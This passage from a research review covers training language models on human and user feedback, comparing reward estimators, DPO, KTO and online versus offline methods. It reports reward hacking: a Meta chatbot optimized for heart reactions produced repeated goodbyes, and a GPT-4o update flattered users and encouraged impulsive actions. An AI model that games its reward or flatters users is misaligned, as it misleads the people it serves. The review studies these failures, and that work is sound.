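| Logged ratings, no estimator | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Estimator trained on pairs | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Estimator trained on ratings | 28.1 | 28.2 |
| Unlimited direct reward | – | 32.5 |

Pairs also did worse than ratings in the simulation, where a formula generated all the feedback, so unreliable raters can't be the main reason. A choice between two translations contains less information than a score for each, and there were only 400 pairs, compared with 800 rated translations.

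Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler argue that reliable feedback produces better estimators and therefore better translation models. Their own filtering experiment offers little support for this. Keeping only the eight most consistent raters raised alpha from 0.28 to 0.51, but the translation model still scored 28.1. The much higher score with unlimited rewards suggests that a shortage of feedback limited the model more than noise did.

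Kreutzer and colleagues (2021) describe this estimator as trained on "only a few hundred cardinal user judgments". But it also learned from 90,000 translations of other texts, which a formula had scored against reference translations and which supplied about four in five of its training batches. They report no estimator trained only on those 90,000 translations, so it is unclear how much of the 1.1-point gain came from human judgement. The shared data may also partly explain why human and simulated feedback gave such similar results.

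### When a model exploits its estimator

Training pushes a model towards outputs that its reward estimator overrates. In 2021, Kreutzer and colleagues considered this bias unmeasured, though the eBay study had already produced an example. Training with an estimator of star ratings there raised the predicted reward from 53.93 to 55.42, but BLEU hardly changed and the edit rate, where lower is better, worsened from 57.6 to 64.3. The estimator had given high scores to translations with major faults.

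Researchers now call this reward model overoptimization. Leo Gao and colleagues studied it systematically in 2022. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that human judgements of every output would have cost too much, so the team used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller models to imitate it. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they found that the gap between a smaller model's score and the true reward grows predictably with the strength of optimization.

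*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows the usual pattern in an artificial example small enough to calculate exactly. The estimator overrates two bad outputs that the starting policy rarely produces. As optimization increases, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40. If the estimator instead overrates a bad output that is already common, the true reward falls from the start. Stopping early therefore protects only against the first kind of error.

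The success of training also depends on which outputs the estimator misjudges. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) tested this by reversing an estimator's scores for either the best or the worst outputs. Errors among the best did little visible damage under light optimization, but performance collapsed when the model moved further from its starting point. An estimator that ranked the best outputs correctly was good enough to train on. A correlation across all outputs, like the one in the 2018 study, is therefore a poor guide to how hard a developer can safely optimize against an estimator.

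### Hearts and thumbs from chatbot users

Meta has since tried the method that Kreutzer and colleagues favour on a far larger scale. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. They trained an estimator on a million logged replies to predict which would get a heart, then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on new replies scored by this estimator and by separate estimators of helpfulness and safety. Finally, they tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each:

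| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users give hearts to only about one reply in a thousand, often at the end of a friendly conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The most heavily optimized model sometimes produced repeated goodbyes, even when the user typed gibberish. Both optimized models produced about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

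The estimator predicted Love reactions well. Across ten earlier models, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of Love reactions, and that rate did increase in the live test. The eBay estimator had to predict ratings of individual titles, whereas Han and colleagues averaged over 10,000 prompts, which removes much of the noise. The fall in helpfulness therefore came mainly from using Love reactions as the goal, and only partly from the estimator's errors. Treating users' reactions as a measure of quality introduces a bias separate from that of replacing users with an estimator.

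OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update caused GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, but it did not measure how much the ratings contributed. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

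This is a problem for the argument that offline training is safer because developers can examine a model before release. When OpenAI examined this model, the automatic evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and had to start withdrawing it within days. The user trials were unlikely to expose the problem because they measured much the same approval that the new reward encouraged. Testing before release protects users only if it also measures something that the training did not optimize.

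### Feedback in users' own words

Chatbot users also complain, correct mistakes and rephrase their questions, and developers can learn more from these messages than from a heart or thumb icon. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such messages in WildChat and LMSYS, two public collections of conversations. Praise was a questionable reward, because the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average and some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. Training two small models to favour praised replies and avoid criticized ones gave mixed results.

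Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new replies for the small models to imitate. Before this training, Mistral-7B scored −19 on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult real requests. It scored 56 after imitating replies to random WildChat prompts and 52 after imitating replies to prompts that had originally led to complaints, but only 32 when GPT-4o-mini had also been given the complaints. On MT-Bench, which has shorter and easier questions, the replies informed by complaints worked best. As at eBay, most of the model's improvement came from copying a better system.

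In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) object that automatic judges overlook what feedback contributes. They inserted errors into good answers and asked two models to revise the answers, with or without a simulated user's complaint. The smaller model fixed 78 per cent of the errors with feedback and 43 per cent without it. In real conversations, feedback raised the smaller model's success rate from 26 to 53 per cent and the larger model's from 70 to 89 per cent.

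They then selected the real cases in which only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem. An AI judge preferred that revision 34 per cent of the time for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller one. This is a serious objection to pairwise comparisons by AI judges, although the evidence from real conversations is weaker than the evidence from inserted errors. Human annotators often disagreed with the automatic check of whether a real problem had been solved (kappa 0.24). The check also measured whether a revision had addressed the user's complaint, which favours a model that has read it. A complaint that helps a model revise one answer may not make it better at answering other questions.

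Others have trained models on such messages. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used users' follow-up messages to rewrite unsatisfactory replies, and training on the results improved instruction-following. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) do without the rewriting. They show the model a logged reply to a conversation, once with the user's next message and once without it, and compare the probabilities of each token. If token i has probability p_i without the message and q_i with it, its training signal is

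$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Training makes a token more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence beginning with "yes" and complains. With the complaint in its context, the model still rates "yes" as appropriate but not the words after it, so training makes only those words less probable. This avoids the credit assignment problem because one complaint produces a separate signal for every token.

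Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on all five reported measures, including a rise from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent on AlpacaEval, which tests how often a judge prefers a model's answers. Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1 per cent, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. The other two models changed little.

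GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the logged replies. Correcting for the difference between them and the model being trained requires token probabilities that were unavailable. Kleine Buening and colleagues train on the log anyway and acknowledge that their objective is biased, much as Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler did when they set every propensity to 1.

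## Offline and online preference training of language models

Since 2021, preference training has become a standard stage in building large language models. Developers collect judgements of which of two answers to a prompt is better and train the model towards the preferred ones. They disagree about whether the model can learn from stored answers alone or must also write new ones as it trains. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence anticipated several problems raised in this dispute, but later papers on it seldom cite theirs, so there is little sign that they influenced it.

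### Direct Preference Optimization

The usual method had two stages. Developers trained a reward model on pairs of answers, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the goal that the two-stage method already had:

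$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π_ref is a reference model, normally the language model as it was before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the new model has moved from it, and β sets the price of moving. This problem has a known solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

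Nobody can compute Z(x), which makes the probabilities add up to 1, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains depends only on how much more probable each answer has become than it was under the reference model:

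$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The loss compares this quantity for the two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)$$

The preferred answer is y_w, the rejected one is y_l, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at sentiment control, summarization and dialogue.

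Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on outputs and feedback that were both collected beforehand. It needs two outputs per input, so it can't use the logs that Kreutzer and colleagues had in mind, which have only one. DPO also needs a reference model, ideally the one that generated the outputs, whereas deterministic propensity matching (DPM) needs only the log. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, cite the 2018 rating study as an example of preference training for translation, but they don't cite the 2021 paper.

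DPO has one of the old degeneracies. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that the objective can improve while the preferred answer loses probability, as long as the rejected answer loses more. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model starts as a copy of the reference, which gives a loss of 0.69. If the preferred answer doubles in probability and the rejected one stays the same, the loss falls to 0.66. If the preferred answer loses half its probability and the rejected one falls to a hundredth of its original probability, the loss falls further, to 0.52, even though the preferred answer has become less likely. The lost probability goes to answers that nobody has judged. Self-normalization has the same weakness, since scaling the probabilities of all the logged outputs by a common factor changes neither objective.

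The preferred answer's probability doesn't always fall in practice. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a term that directly rewards this probability. The term brought no benefit in online and semi-online runs on mathematics, where the probability had not fallen much without it.

### KTO and single judgements

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) returned to single judgements. Its argument for them resembles that of Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2021): preference pairs are scarce and expensive, while companies can quickly and cheaply collect ratings of single answers as "good" or "bad". The method takes its name from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

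KTO uses the same r_θ as DPO. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the two models, which is the average of this quantity over the model's own answers. Each answer then gets a value:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if people marked it good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if people marked it bad}\end{cases}$$

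*MR-Align* (2025), which applies KTO to factual accuracy, writes the loss as the average of λ − v. The constants λ_D and λ_U let a developer weight good and bad answers differently. Training pushes good answers above the reference point and bad ones below it, so KTO can discourage a bad output, which plain DPM cannot. The push fades once a bad answer is far below the reference point, because the logistic curve flattens.

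Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO by splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad example. KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, and it could match DPO with up to 90 per cent fewer good examples. A version of PPO that trained on stored answers, with a reward of +1 or −1, also did as well as DPO on every model except the largest.

Most of these labels came from public preference datasets, in which people had compared answers, although Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO's success does not depend on labels from comparisons. A company could apply KTO to a log of single ratings, with its deployed model as the reference. But no choice of loss can make ratings like eBay's useful, because training on them worked no better than training on shuffled ratings.

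### Baselines and stale samples

A related problem has appeared in reinforcement learning that is nominally online. Generating and scoring answers takes time, so models often train on answers from a slightly older version of themselves. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of this kind, trains on such answers without any correction. If μ is the older model and V the baseline, the objective is

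$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r(y)-V)\log\pi(y)\big]$$

As with deterministic logs, the baseline changes what the model learns. Writing V^μ for the old model's average reward shows why:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(r-V^\mu)\log\pi\big] + (V^\mu - V)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\log\pi\big]$$

The last term rewards the new model for imitating the old one, and *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets it the same way. A baseline below the average encourages this imitation and keeps the new model close to the old one, while a baseline above the average pushes the new model away from the old one's answers in general.

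Arnal and colleagues prove that, when every answer has its own adjustable parameter, a baseline below the average reward lets the new model improve on the old one and keep a range of answers. Once the baseline reaches the average, the model typically ends up giving a single answer. They then trained Llama 8B on high-school mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and refreshed the older copy of the model every 250 steps. All seven runs with the average as the baseline collapsed, but lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training stable.

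Kreutzer and colleagues also recommended the average reward as the baseline, but their loss is safer in one respect. It multiplies the reward by π, the output's probability, so the push against a bad output shrinks as that output becomes less likely. REINFORCE multiplies the reward by log π instead, so a model can improve its score without limit by making one bad answer ever less likely. Le Roux and colleagues identify this as the cause of collapse.

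Their remedy, TOPR, applies the full update for good answers but multiplies the update for a bad answer by π/μ, capped at 1. A bad answer that has fallen to a hundredth of its old probability therefore gets a hundredth of the update. If every μ were 1, this multiplier would equal the weight that DPM gives to a bad output.

However, DPM applies the same weight to good outputs, so a model learns slowly from a good answer it rarely gives. The problem is worse for long answers. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, an answer of 100 tokens has a weight about 38,000 times that of an answer of 200 tokens. Applied literally, DPM would give most long chatbot replies almost no weight.

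Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR by training Llama 3 8B on stored solutions to school arithmetic problems, with 16 solutions per problem. Uncorrected REINFORCE improved at first and then produced mostly malformed answers. PPO stalled, and DPO did better but remained well behind TOPR.

TOPR and asymmetric REINFORCE lead to opposite advice about the baseline. Setting it to the average reward gives good and bad answers equal total weight. Le Roux and colleagues got the best results with TOPR when good answers had only 10 to 20 per cent of the weight. When half the answers in a dataset are correct, their formula puts that baseline between 0.6 and 0.8, well above the average of 0. For asymmetric REINFORCE, Arnal and colleagues recommend a baseline below the average. The advice differs because TOPR's taper makes bad answers safe to learn from, while asymmetric REINFORCE has no such protection.

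Research from 2026 supports the general point but not a single remedy:

- *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) also interprets the lower baseline as imitation of the model that produced the data. It derives a guarantee that requires the data to cover one good policy, rather than everything a model might do.
- *ASymPO* (2026) finds that an average baseline may fail to balance good and bad answers even when their rewards cancel, because the current model can assign the two groups very different probabilities.
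- In a comparison on seven mathematics benchmarks, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports an average of 48.4 for asymmetric REINFORCE and 46.4 for GRPO, a widely used relative of PPO. But asymmetric REINFORCE did worse on the three sets of competition problems from AMC and AIME.

Arnal and colleagues draw eight answers per prompt and compare each answer's reward with the average for that prompt. This doesn't work with logs of user ratings, which usually have one answer per prompt, because the average then equals that answer's reward and the difference is zero. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2021) therefore use the average reward over all inputs, which penalizes a decent translation of a difficult sentence if its reward is below that average.

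### Evidence on offline and online training

In comparisons of offline and online preference training, the "online" training usually still uses offline feedback, because a reward model rather than live users scores the new answers. These comparisons therefore measure the value of fresh outputs but do not measure the danger of learning from live users.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind ran an early controlled comparison of online and offline training. They used the same loss for both on four public datasets and changed only where the answers came from. They used a "golden" preference model in place of human judges. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally gave better results, and its best results were higher on all four datasets. Tuning can't explain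 the gap, since they tried many settings for offline training and only one for online.

Tang and colleagues found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the stored answers fully explained the difference. Offline training made models better at telling which of two answers people preferred, but worse at writing answers. Offline results improved when the stored answers resembled what the starting model would write, which is roughly how online training begins.

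The gap is puzzling because the reward model learns from the same human judgements as offline DPO. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two approaches have the same best solution under idealized conditions. One condition is that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of rewards. Passing judgements through a reward model can lose information but cannot add any, and new answers from the language model contain no new human judgements.

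Yet online training clearly outperformed offline training in their experiments on summarizing Reddit posts. They used DPO with the same settings for both. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whether they used all the human data or a fraction of it. Nearly tripling the number of posts used for online training barely helped.

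Swamy and colleagues think the reason is that a good summary is easier to recognize than to write. The reward model learns the easier task first, which narrows the search for a model that writes well. Kreutzer and colleagues had made the same conjecture in 2021, when they called learning a reward estimator the "arguably simpler problem". To test this explanation, Swamy and colleagues chose two tasks in which judging should be about as hard as writing. The online advantage shrank to about one point with two-word summaries, and disappeared when the reward was word overlap with a hidden reference summary. These results fit the explanation well, but the two-word test involved no human preferences, because GPT-4o produced, ranked and judged the summaries.

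Lanchantin and colleagues asked how fresh the answers need to be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how many training steps passed before the model that wrote the answers was replaced by the current one. A program checked the mathematics, and a reward model scored the chat replies:

| Training | Math500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 |
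| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9 | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO, refreshed every step | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO, refreshed every step | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Occasional refreshing recovered nearly all of the advantage of online training. Waiting 100 steps between refreshes made no measurable difference on mathematics, but training at that interval was too unstable for chat. The AlpacaEval figures use GPT-4 as the judge. With GPT-4o instead, fully online DPO still led offline DPO by more than 20 points.

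Neither Swamy and colleagues nor Lanchantin and colleagues cite the 2021 paper, but their results support the estimator method it favoured and are evidence against training on the log alone.

### The case for offline methods

Fully offline training has practical advantages. DPO doesn't need to generate answers during training, a step that is slow and requires extra hardware. In most of their experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 processors for training and eight more only to generate answers. Offline training can also reuse expensive data, while strictly online training discards each answer after one update. Arnal and colleagues note that fully online training can become infeasible when a reward takes minutes or hours to arrive, as human feedback often does.

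Online training also gives a model more opportunity to exploit its reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues found that chat replies grew longer because their reward model gave longer replies higher scores. Online training on chat alone lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent. But a developer could discover such damage by testing the model before release. The need for testing is therefore a reason to keep live users out of the training loop, but not a reason to prefer stored outputs to fresh ones.

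### Kreutzer's later work and live updating

Kreutzer's later papers move towards online training in this limited sense. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian et al., 2024), which she co-authored, argues that many of PPO's components are unnecessary for language models that already write well. In its experiments, simpler variants of REINFORCE outperformed both PPO and DPO. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang et al., 2024), which she also co-authored, compares DPO with an online variant of REINFORCE in multilingual training and finds that the online method does better. Both papers use a reward model to score new outputs, so they are consistent with the 2021 position on live users.

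Cursor, which makes a code editor, has switched to online training for one product. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how the company trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor releases a version, records which suggestions users accept, trains on that data and releases the next version. Releasing a version and collecting the data took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher.

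The company illustrated its reward with a simple scheme: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent.

Cursor's experience shows that frequent updating from live users can work, but its conditions are favourable. A programmer can easily ignore a bad suggestion, and accepting one is closer to real use than giving a star rating. Cursor also handles more than 400 million requests a day, so a few hostile users have little influence. These protections are weaker for a general chatbot, because bad advice can do harm before anyone rates it and users may reward flattery, as they seem to have done with GPT-4o. The live learners of 2016 and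 2017 updated after every judgement, whereas Cursor trains on batches of logged reactions. Its system is therefore closer to the repeated offline training that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues described, with each round taking hours instead of months.
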